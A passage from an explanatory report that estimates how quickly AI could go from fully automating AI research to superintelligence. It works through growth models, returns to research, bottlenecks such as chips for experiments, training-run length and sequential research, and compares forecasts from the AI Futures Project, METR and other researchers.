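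The length of the window depends on how many years of ordinary progress separate full research automation from superintelligence. Davidson and Houlden guess that it takes about six years of progress to reach an AI that is superintelligent at AI research, and tentatively suggest another four to reach one that is superintelligent at everything. On those guesses, their model gives roughly a 20% chance that the window from full research automation lasts a year or less. If six years of progress were enough, as in Greenblatt's description of a millionfold gain, the chance would be between 20% and 60%.

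### A worked example

Davidson and Houlden's model is simple enough to run by hand. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months. With the median speed-up of 8, the first doubling after full research automation takes 3/8 of a month, or about 11 days. Each later doubling takes this many times as long as the one before:

2^(*p* × (1/r − 1))

The parameter *p* replaces λ. It accounts for both duplicated effort and the diminishing value of adding researchers without adding chips for experiments. Davidson and Houlden's median for *p* is 0.3, with a range of 0.15 to 0.6. Eth and Davidson ignored both effects, in effect setting *p* to 1. In their calculation, each doubling took 35% longer than the last if r was 0.7.

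With *p* at 0.3 and *r* at 0.7, the exponent is 0.3 × (1/0.7 − 1) = 0.129, so each doubling takes 1.093 times as long as the last. With *r* at 1.2, the exponent is −0.05 and each doubling takes 0.966 times as long as the last. Twenty doublings, which make software about a million times as efficient, take 0.375 × (1 − *q*^20)/(1 − *q*) months, where *q* is the ratio of each doubling's length to the previous one's. The last two columns of the table add a ceiling, which lowers *r* by the same amount with every doubling until *r* reaches zero.

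| Initial r | No ceiling | Ceiling 88 doublings away | Ceiling 44 doublings away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 19.9 months | 28 months | 49 months |
| 1.0 | 7.5 months | 8.8 months | 11.4 months |
| 1.2 | 5.5 months | 6.1 months | 7.3 months |

Davidson and Houlden's median distance to the limits is 11 years of ordinary progress. They describe converting this at four doublings a year, which gives a ceiling of 44 doublings. But their results include runs with ten years of overall progress in one year, which takes 80 doublings on their assumptions. That is eight doublings for each year of ordinary progress, so a ceiling of 88 fits their results better. With a ceiling of 44, an r that starts at 1.2 falls below 1 after eight doublings and progress begins to slow, but the ceiling adds less than two months. If r starts at 0.7, the same ceiling more than doubles the total time, because returns that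 were already poor get steadily worse.

Davidson and Houlden count each doubling of training efficiency as about two doublings of software, because more efficient training also gives the company a more capable AI. The millionfold gain in their model, which is 20 doublings of software, is therefore roughly a thousandfold gain in effective compute, or about three years of recent progress. A millionfold gain in effective compute would take about 40 doublings of software. Without a ceiling, that would take eight months if r were 1.2 and more than 11 years if r were 0.7. With r starting at 1.2 and the farther ceiling, it would take 15 months.

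The initial speed-up matters about as much as r. All the times in the table are inversely proportional to it, so the 5.5 months become 22 if software progress is only twice as fast at the start, and six weeks if it is 32 times as fast. The value of *p* matters much less if r is above 1. With *p* varied across its whole range, the 5.5 months become between 4.2 and 6.4, while the 19.9 months for an r of 0.7 become between 12 and 66.

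An r below 1 therefore doesn't guarantee a long window. Eth and Davidson give an extreme example in which r is 0.9 but the first doubling takes only three days. Progress slows continuously, but the first year still brings about five years' worth of progress at today's rate, and the second year brings about one and a half.

### Tenfold in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues' September 2026 article has brought these estimates to a wider audience. Its authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto. They calculate that if r stayed at the levels Ho and Whitfill estimated and nothing else held research back, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

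For this calculation they averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates for the three fields, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 76% as long as the last, and the pace rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. They used recent estimates of training efficiency to set the first doubling at 4.5 months, which gave a total of 17 months for nine doublings. By the same arithmetic, the next 11 doublings would take less than two months, so software would be a million times as efficient after about 19 months.

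The weak point is λ, because a value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, as if they never duplicated each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call an exponent above 1 unrealistic and warn that the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately. They have more confidence in the ratio of the two, but the figure of 1.5 years depends on the difference, which they say the data can't determine well.

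If we keep Chan and colleagues' ratio of 1.39 but use Davidson and Houlden's 0.3 for duplicated effort, each doubling takes 94% as long as the last, and the pace rises tenfold only after about 40 doublings, or six years. By then software would be about a trillion times as efficient, roughly where Davidson and colleagues guessed it might reach its physical limits. However, Chan and colleagues also leave out any immediate jump in speed when AI takes over the research, which makes their estimate of the window too long. If software progress immediately became eight times as fast, it would already be most of the way to a tenfold increase.

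These papers don't independently confirm one another. Eth and Davidson both co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, and Davidson also co-wrote the simulation. The measured values of r come mostly from Epoch AI, which used much the same method each time. If counting researchers or papers is a bad way to measure research effort, all the estimates have the same error. Chan and colleagues point to another shared problem. The data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from having more chips. In that case, r would be lower for a company whose stock of chips had stopped growing.

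## Bottlenecks that could lengthen the window

The shortest estimates of the window assume that a company with enough AI researchers can keep speeding up its research. But researchers need chips for their experiments, some of their tasks may take years to automate, and training a model takes time no matter how many researchers there are.

### Chips for experiments

If a company replaces a thousand human researchers with a million AIs but adds no chips for experiments, each researcher gets a thousandth as much computing power as before. Whether that matters depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company increases its computing power per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power.

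Whitfill and Wu combine computing power *K* and research labour *L* in a standard formula:

effective research = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ sets how much computing power matters at the start. The table shows what the formula implies if γ is 0.5 and computing power stays fixed.

| σ | Effective research with 100 times the labour | Effective research with unlimited labour |
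|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 10 times | no limit |
| 2.58 | 35 times | no limit |

If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips caps research. Whitfill and Wu show that progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, a condition they consider fairly implausible.

However, the window could be short even if progress did not keep accelerating. Suppose software efficiency now triples every year and its pace rises in proportion to effective research. With σ at 0.5, a millionfold improvement would take more than six years. With σ at 0.8, it would take about two years and four months with 100 times the labour, and less than ten months with unlimited labour. These figures don't account for ideas getting harder to find, but they show that the time needed depends heavily on how far σ is below 1.

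To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing power became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. The companies used much more computing power per employee, which suggests that chips can replace people fairly easily. The analysis gave a σ of 2.58, based on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Their other analysis assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's leading models, because results from small models may not carry over. It therefore replaces computing power with the number of such experiments the company can afford. Leading models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as chips got cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable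 from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on how much computing power the companies used for research. They relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing power for research as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. The first estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when they calculated the price of computing power differently.

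In a 2025 post, Tom Davidson doubts that chips would limit research so much. He argues that a low σ is implausible because it implies that even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could barely speed up progress. In his view, they could choose better experiments, learn more from small ones and work on improvements that need little computing power. He also points out that algorithms kept improving while the number of near-frontier experiments companies could run did not grow.

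Participants in a 2025 discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* disagreed about how to read that history. One noted that the computing power available for research had grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, so the range in which neither chips nor people were the bottleneck couldn't be narrow. Another replied that the extra computing power would probably have stopped helping if nobody had been allowed to run an experiment larger than AlexNet. A company with a fixed stock of chips would face a similar limit, although better algorithms would let it do more with those chips.

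The main question is whether AI gets better at extrapolating from small experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, a constant ability to extrapolate doesn't affect whether progress accelerates. If the ability kept improving, the same chips would yield more and more useful experiments. Extrapolating well is part of research taste, so AI with excellent taste could ease the bottleneck that would limit AI with only excellent coding skills.

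### Tasks that resist automation

AI could also be superb at most research tasks and unable to do the rest. Tadepalli models this by separating capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. As the technology level *A* rises, efficiency grows in proportion to *A*^η and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to *A*^(−μ). With chips and human staff fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these conditions hold:

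efficiency: λη > β

capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β

As in the basic growth equation, λ accounts for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find. Here σ measures how well one research task can substitute for another, and Tadepalli's main estimate is 0.61. The efficiency condition requires a doubling of cumulative research effort to more than double the AI labour that the same chips supply. The capability condition requires it to also more than double the ceiling that the remaining human tasks put on research.

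That ceiling is the human workforce multiplied by (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where α is the share of tasks AI can do and σ measures how easily tasks substitute for one another. When AI can do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour raises research capacity only about sixfold. At 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold, but it would be tenfold if tasks couldn't substitute for one another at all. Faster AI can't raise this ceiling. AI that can do more tasks does raise it, but research capacity won't grow much if there are too few copies to do those tasks.

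Tadepalli estimates the returns for each condition by dividing one side by the other, and the condition holds if the result is above 1. For efficiency, the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grow about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these two factors is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, the ratio is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

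The capability estimate comes from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the distribution of METR's task lengths that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needed people. Software accounts for a little under half of the growth in the time horizon, and only that part counts when the number of chips is fixed. The calculation assumes that a research task's difficulty for AI depends on its length. If the last tasks to be automated are hard for some other reason, such as needing good judgement about which questions matter, the estimate of 3.45 is too high.

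Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Only efficiency fell short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because that figure depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. Both conditions held in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of that rate range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. The lowest estimate counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale. Most of the gains in that analysis came from changes that help more as models get larger, and a company with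 a fixed stock of chips might benefit less from those.

The model leaves out chips for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of them would stop an explosion that passes both tests. It also treats AI with better judgement than any human researcher as merely more efficient, which may understate how fast such AI could improve itself. Narrowly failing a test, for example with an r slightly below 1, would not guarantee a long window.

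Progress elsewhere in the economy could compensate for weak returns in software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research sectors that make each other more productive and an economy that reinvests some of its extra output in research. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of the work in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years. In the model, bottlenecks don't change this result as long as tasks are automated fast enough. This makes a permanent stall less likely, but six years would be a long window compared with the months in some software-only estimates.

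### Generation time

Each round of improvement also takes time, because a company has to find the improvement, build it into a new AI system and put that system to work. But the growth equation treats progress as continuous, so a better algorithm immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of one round the generation time and shows that progress can't reach infinity by a finite date unless the generation time approaches zero.

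One of Ord's examples, from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, starts with AI researchers who take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The total approaches four years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. But the twentieth would have to take about two minutes. If no doubling can take less than three months, each one after the fourth takes three months, and 20 doublings take seven years and nine months.

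Even if each generation takes less time than the last, there may be no date by which infinitely many have finished. If generations take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit.

Growth can still be faster than exponential with a fixed generation time. Suppose a company completes a round of improvement every three months, and the first four rounds improve its AI 2-fold, 4-fold, 8-fold and 16-fold. The AI is 1,024 times as good after a year and, if the pattern continues, about 69 billion times as good after two. The growth rate keeps rising, but the AI's capability is finite on every date. Ord considers this kind of growth more realistic than the vertical climb that the usual equations produce when r is above 1.

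If training a leading model takes three months, a company can complete at most four full rounds a year. How long the window lasts then depends on how much each round achieves. For a millionfold gain in effective compute, the arithmetic is:

| Gain in each three-month round | Rounds needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 13 | 3 years 3 months |
| 10-fold | 6 | 1 year 6 months |
| 32-fold | 4 | 1 year |

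A 32-fold gain is about half the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, measured in orders of magnitude, so a one-year window would require an advance of that size every three months. That would be extraordinary, but a three-month training run doesn't rule it out. A window of a few weeks is much harder to reconcile with a training run that long.

A company could also use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If its training became 12 times as efficient, the company could cut a 12-week run to three weeks and still train the next model with three times as much effective compute. Some improvements need no new training run. An AI can rewrite the software around it, such as the tools it uses and the way it breaks up a task, in seconds. Ord expects these quick loops of self-improvement to stop producing gains soon if the model doesn't change, and thinks every loop has some minimum time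 that AI can't remove.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which the length of the development cycle limits the acceleration once research is fast enough. In that model, the industry can accelerate even if no single company could alone, as long as improvements spread between companies. A generation time measured at one company might therefore miss part of the feedback loop.

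In Ord's most likely sequence, the growth rate first climbs as AI replaces people and the generation time falls. Progress then settles into a much faster exponential and finally levels off. This doesn't make the window safe, because Ord points out that even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, it would deliver a decade of progress every year. At that pace, a gap that now represents six years of progress would close in about seven months.

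### Research that has to happen in sequence

If a discovery takes ten week-long experiments that must run one after another, it takes at least ten weeks, even for a company with a million AI researchers. The growth equation doesn't include this limit. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) works out what changes when a model does include it.

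Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, proposes that the amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing up and combining their work, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual results hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI technology in general, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

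This weakens the case for an explosion from measurements of r. Past research teams grew slowly enough that coordination technology could probably keep up, so the historical data are weak evidence of what happens when the workforce suddenly grows a thousandfold. In Trammell's model, an r above 1 is no longer enough to establish an explosion, though an r below 1 still rules one out.

AIs doing research can share code, experiment logs and complete memories without years of training, so replacing people with them could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. Individual AIs might also become more intelligent, which would help even when adding more of them does not. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

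Nobody has measured how serious the limit is. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and recording how much each group achieves in a fixed period. If nobody does this, the first large-scale evidence may come from the companies that automate their research.

### The wider sceptical case

Some doubt that AI research will be automated before most other work. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), reject the popular view that AI will transform the economy mainly by speeding up research. Part of their case is that research and development has contributed only about 20% of labour productivity growth, according to the summary in *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*. That is a reason to expect most of AI's economic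 value to come from other work, but it doesn't show that AI research can't accelerate. A company could build superintelligence before its AI had contributed much to economic output.

Erdil and Barnett's argument about automation matters more for the window. They point out that most of a researcher's tasks require not only reasoning but also acting independently, handling images and other kinds of data, and keeping track of a long project. By the time AI could do all of this, they argue, it could do most other jobs too. Full research automation would then come late, when AI could already replace most workers, and governments would be less likely to miss it.

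The rapid growth in METR's time horizon has weakened the part of this argument about long projects. Being able to automate a job is also different from actually automating it. An AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day it finishes training, while a hospital or a bank might need years to reorganise its work. Research could therefore accelerate well before there was a clear warning in unemployment figures, even if AI became able to automate research and other work at the same time.

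In a reply to commenters on Erdil and Barnett's article, one of them wrote that AI would in the long run reach or exceed human performance in virtually all domains. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the automation company Mechanize, give a similar view in the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. They expect the most transformative AI after 2045 and don't find an intelligence explosion plausible, but they expect the economy to start doubling every year or two.

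In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adapt and safety concerns limit its use where mistakes could have serious consequences. They also doubt that AI can do much better than trained people at tasks such as forecasting elections, where they think chance limits how well anyone can do. If enough tasks are like that, there might never be an AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually everything.

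Their argument about adoption is the weaker of the two reasons to expect a long window, because it doesn't apply to AI companies' own research. In a joint article in late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with members of the AI Futures Project that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. They still disagree about how likely that is.

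### Delays, slowdowns and ceilings

The effect of a bottleneck depends on which milestone starts the window. If AI needs three more years to learn the last research tasks after it masters coding, a window that starts at the Automated Coder becomes three years longer, while one that starts at full research automation opens later but stays the same length. Erdil and Barnett's argument mostly concerns delays to the opening, which would give governments more time to prepare but not necessarily more time once the window opens.

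Three things slow progress after either milestone: scarce chips for experiments, long training runs, and research that has to happen in sequence. These delays largely overlap, so the total is less than their sum. If training runs alone would stretch a millionfold gain to 18 months and experiments alone would stretch it to 28, both together could stretch it to close to 28 months, not 46. Removing the training delay would then save little time.

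Progress could also stop short of superintelligence. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and available training data. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems with checkable answers, and those gains may not carry over to work that is hard to grade. An AI could then far surpass people at mathematics and programming while remaining an ordinary strategist or manager. The window would stay open until someone found a better method, which might take a few months or decades.

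A government would have trouble telling whether AI progress had reached a limit or only slowed temporarily. Ord shows that growth over a limited period can't establish whether an explosion will follow, since weak returns at one stage can be followed by much stronger ones. Two disappointing model releases would be some evidence of a longer window, but they would not justify postponing a ban that takes years to enact.

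## Simulating the steps from automated coding to superintelligence

Most of the models described so far treat research ability as one quantity that grows smoothly. The AI Futures Project instead uses milestones to divide the window into steps and estimates each step separately, so its forecasts allow for AI that masters coding before it can choose experiments well. The project's first forecast of this kind, in April 2025, gave a window of about a year, and its later model usually gives a longer one.

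### The AI 2027 forecast

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), written to support the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates the time from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. The superhuman coder is a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. The company that builds it could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI coders as it has human researchers, each working 30 times as fast as its best human coder. The forecast assumes that this AI arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario, and that the company's computing power then stops growing.

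For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how many years the company's human researchers would need without help from AI, then divided that time by the speed-up that AI would provide. The superhuman researcher in the table is as good as the company's best human researcher, with the same advantages in speed and numbers as the superhuman coder. The gap between the superintelligent researcher and the company's best human researcher is twice the gap between the company's best and median human researchers.

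| Milestone | Median date | Speed-up of software research | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5-fold | 4 years |
| Superhuman researcher | July 2027 | 25-fold | 19 years |
| Superintelligent researcher | November 2027 | 250-fold | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000-fold | |

In the median forecast, AI does research in 13 months that would take humans about 118 years. The step from superhuman to superintelligent researcher, for example, requires 19 years of human research. At a constant 25-fold speed-up, that work would take nine months, and at 250-fold it would take four weeks. If the speed-up rises from 25-fold to 250-fold by a constant percentage for each year of human work completed, the step takes about three and a half months.

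Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the 19 years by assuming that AI would match the company's median researcher after a total of ten years of human research at the 2025 pace, and its best researcher after five more. That is a 1.5-fold increase in accumulated research, from 10 years to 15. The next gap is defined as twice as large, so accumulated research has to grow 1.5-fold twice more, to about 34 years, which takes another 19. If going from the median researcher to the best took ten years instead of five, the same formula would give 60 years for the next step, and the three and a half months would become 11 months.

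The speed-ups are also rough estimates. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but research only five times as fast, because people would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. They got the fivefold figure by multiplying guesses about separate gains, such as wasting less computing power on experiments with bugs. Extending this method to the superhuman researcher gave a 417-fold speed-up, which they rejected as too high. They used 25 instead, close to two estimates they had made from surveys of AI researchers.

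One of the surveys covered eight people who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, all friends of the researchers who ran it. Their median answer was that a company would progress 6.25 times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one, rather than its median one. Better choice of experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25. Two successive 3.25-fold gains multiply to roughly ten, which raises the speed-up from 25 to 250.

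The 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. This range understates the uncertainty because the simulation varied the human research times but treated the speed-ups as known. Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch expected the first steps to take longer than Kokotajlo and Lifland did. They estimated about six and a half months from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher and a year for the next step, while Kokotajlo and Lifland expected less than four months for each.

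### Criticism of the AI 2027 models

The blogger titotal wrote a long critique of the project's modelling, mainly of AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which estimates when the superhuman coder will arrive. Most of the critique therefore concerns when the window opens, not how long it lasts. Lifland told AXRP that titotal had made some good points and that he had adjusted the model in response, but he thought titotal was too dismissive of this kind of work in general.

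The project later found a more serious mistake in the timelines model. The model assumed that if AI made software research twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely, even though improvements get harder to find. The takeoff forecast doesn't have this flaw because its estimates of human research time already allow for the growing difficulty, which is partly why they rise from 4 years to 19 and then to 95.

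In the same interview, Daniel Filan raised the broader objection that someone with different intuitions could choose a curve that fits the past data just as well but doesn't rise sharply until 2045. Lifland agreed that forecasters can't avoid this problem until they find a trend that more people are willing to extrapolate. The objection is even stronger for estimates of the window's length, because there are no past data on how fast AI improves once it does all the research.

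### The December 2025 model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both forecasts with the AI Futures Model, a single simulation that also lets the company's computing power grow. The model first estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive, extrapolating METR's time horizon and adjusting for changes in the growth of chips and research staff. It then simulates the step from the Automated Coder to full research automation. How long that step takes depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's research taste already is, and how quickly its taste improves. In the simulation, AI then does all the research and keeps improving itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

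The model separates coding from taste because a shortage of chips for experiments limits them differently. Lifland recalled that in the model even unlimited coding labour speeds up research only about 15-fold. An AI with five times better taste, however, gets five times as much value from experiments on the same chips. The fastest takeoffs in the simulation are therefore usually those where taste improves quickly.

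### When better taste is enough to accelerate progress

The project examines whether improvements in taste could keep speeding up progress after full research automation, with no more chips and no better coding. The answer depends on two numbers, β and *m*. β measures how much harder ideas get to find. Making software ten times as efficient takes 10^β times as much accumulated research. *m* measures how much taste improves as software becomes more efficient. A tenfold gain in efficiency improves the AI's taste enough to make research 10^*m* times as fast. Each doubling of the research speed-up takes less time than the last if *m* is larger than β. The ratio *m*/β plays the same role as r in the growth equation.

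In Lifland's median case, β is 0.315 and *m* is 0.248. For better taste to double the pace of research, software has to become about 16 times as efficient, since 16^0.248 is 2. That requires about 2.4 times as much accumulated research, since 16^0.315 is 2.4. The next doubling therefore involves 2.4 times as much work as the last, but the company works only twice as fast, so it takes 20% longer. With the median settings of the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling took about 70% as long as the last.

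These are medians of very uncertain inputs. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of Lifland's simulations, and in 17% they accelerated at least as strongly as in the *AI 2027* forecast. The project attributes most of the difference between the two models to how quickly AI's research taste improves. It estimated that speed for the new model from how quickly AI had passed through the range of human ability on other measures. According to Lifland, nobody had published a study of how AI's research taste improves.

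Superintelligence can also arrive without this kind of acceleration, because computing power keeps growing and better coding still helps a little. In Lifland's median simulation, superintelligence came about five years after the Automated Coder. Some runs went from full research automation to superintelligence in only months, while in others progress stalled until the company had more chips.

Here too, the estimate depends on the starting milestone. Lifland's simulations reached superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder 26% of the time. They gave a 38% chance that it would follow the superhuman coder as quickly as in the median *AI 2027* forecast, which was also about a year. The superhuman coder is a more demanding milestone, so less progress remains between it and superintelligence.

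### From the model's output to a forecast

Lifland doesn't take the model's results as his own forecast. Dividing the December 2025 probabilities into separate periods shows where he changed them most:

| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Model | Lifland's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| More than 3 years | 57% | 40% |

He mostly moved probability from windows of more than three years to windows of one to three years. His main reason was that the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy, which could keep a takeoff going when taste alone wasn't enough.

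Lifland's other reason for expecting a faster takeoff was that a company with a vast supply of AI researchers could shift its work toward problems that need a lot of thought and few experiments. The model assumes that the mix of research stays roughly as it is now. He also thought that unknown mistakes in the model would, on balance, mean a slower takeoff than it predicts, but he gave more weight to the reasons for a faster one.

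Kokotajlo also shifted probability towards faster takeoffs. He called this the best available model of an intelligence explosion but trusted it less on the length of takeoff than on the arrival date of the Automated Coder. He expected little new evidence on takeoff over the following year and thought disagreements about how to model it mattered more than the value of any single input. In particular, he wanted to look again at work that must happen in sequence, since the model treats chips for experiments as the main bottleneck.

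### The August 2026 update

The AI Futures Project made two changes in August 2026 that affect the window in opposite directions. One change, simulating the training run of the leading AI system, made takeoff somewhat slower under both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's settings. The idea came from research for the project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence. The simulation also lets the project estimate the effects of a government restricting the computing power available for AI development.

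The other change makes takeoff faster. After seeing P-Zero Research's preliminary tests of research taste, Lifland raised his estimates of how quickly AI's taste improves and of how much better the top researchers' taste is than the median researcher's. Brendan Halstead, who published his own settings for the first time, chose higher values partly because of the same tests. Kokotajlo's estimate of the rate of improvement was already higher than theirs.

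To see how much this matters, we can hold β at Lifland's December value and assume that *m* is proportional to both the rate at which taste improves and the logarithm of the gap between top and median researchers. The last column gives the time for the pace of research to double five times, making it 32 times as fast, if the first doubling takes three months.

| Settings | Rate of taste improvement | Top researcher's taste compared with median | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings |
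|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 times | 1.21 | 23 months |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 times | 1.07 | 17 months |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 times | 0.92 | 13 months |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 times | 0.89 | 12 months |

The forecasters also disagree about other inputs, and the table leaves out training time and new chips, so it doesn't give their actual forecasts. But it shows that fairly small differences in a quantity researchers have only just begun to measure put them on opposite sides of the threshold for acceleration.

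Halstead also adjusted the model's results for the time from Automated Coder to top-expert AI. Because the model still leaves out automated chip research and production, he gave each simulation an upper limit of two, five or ten years, or no limit, each with a 25% chance. At most half of his simulations can therefore take longer than five years. He also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, in case the model omits research steps that have to happen one after another. The project had overlooked retraining until recently, and he thought it might have overlooked similar delays.

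The assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible also dates from this update. The project's earlier supplementary material implied that its forecasters allowed for political and other non-technical delays, although some of them explicitly assumed no such delays. Comparing the new forecasts with older ones is therefore a little unreliable, even when both come from the same person.

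Lifland's median of two years from Automated Coder to superintelligence predates all of this. AXRP released its interview with him in August 2026 but recorded it months earlier, when Claude Opus 4.6 was new. Kokotajlo's median early that year was about a year and a half. Longer training and faster-improving taste shift the estimates in opposite directions, so both medians are still reasonable rough guides to what the two forecasters expect.

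The update also gives a better idea of when the window might open. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already makes programmers at leading companies twice as productive, that the gain (the productivity multiplier minus 1) doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a multiplier of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028, close to the mid-2028 median he gave in the AI Futures Project's first update of the year. Halstead gives a 60% chance that it arrives by January 2030.

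Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagree about when top-expert AI will arrive. A commenter on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noticed that Kokotajlo's median was now less than two and a half years away, which puts it before early 2029, and that the gap between his median and Lifland's hadn't narrowed. One of the forecasters replied that this was "somewhat concerning". If people who built a model together and discuss it regularly can't agree on the date, a government shouldn't expect the model to settle it.

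The project also compares its *AI 2027* scenario with events so far, and estimates that AI has progressed at roughly 70–90% of the predicted pace. This is a respectable result for such a specific forecast, but it covers only the period before the window between human-level AI and superintelligence. A forecaster could be right about progress up to automated coding and still be badly wrong about what follows.

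### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and its date for the Automated Coder is very sensitive to some of them. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR found that changing one parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, could move that date from 2028 to 2049. Kwa built an alternative with eight parameters to find out which conclusions survive without the detail. Its central equation is:

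growth rate of *S* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(−β)

*S* is again software efficiency, *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is computing power, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra computing power help.

METR's range for α is about 0.1 to 0.35. Automating 99% of tasks increases the labour per remaining task a hundredfold, but with α in this range, that multiplies the pace of research by only about 1.6 to 5. Much of the remaining speedup comes from computing power, which the model assumes grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that.

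The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. In most simulations, AI becomes between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035, and research output grows between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by then, even though Kwa deliberately left out superhuman research taste and assumed that AI never fully automates research. He concluded that extremely powerful AI was likely by the mid-2030s even if the mechanisms behind the AI Futures Model's fastest scenarios didn't work.

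Kwa's model is meant to predict when research automation arrives, not how long superintelligence takes afterwards, and he notes that superhuman taste could make takeoff faster than the model predicts. The model is still relevant to a ban that would take effect late. In its scenario, software becomes thousands or millions of times as efficient while AI approaches full research automation without reaching it, so a law that took effect only when AI could replace every human researcher would never apply.

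## What surveys and forecasting panels say

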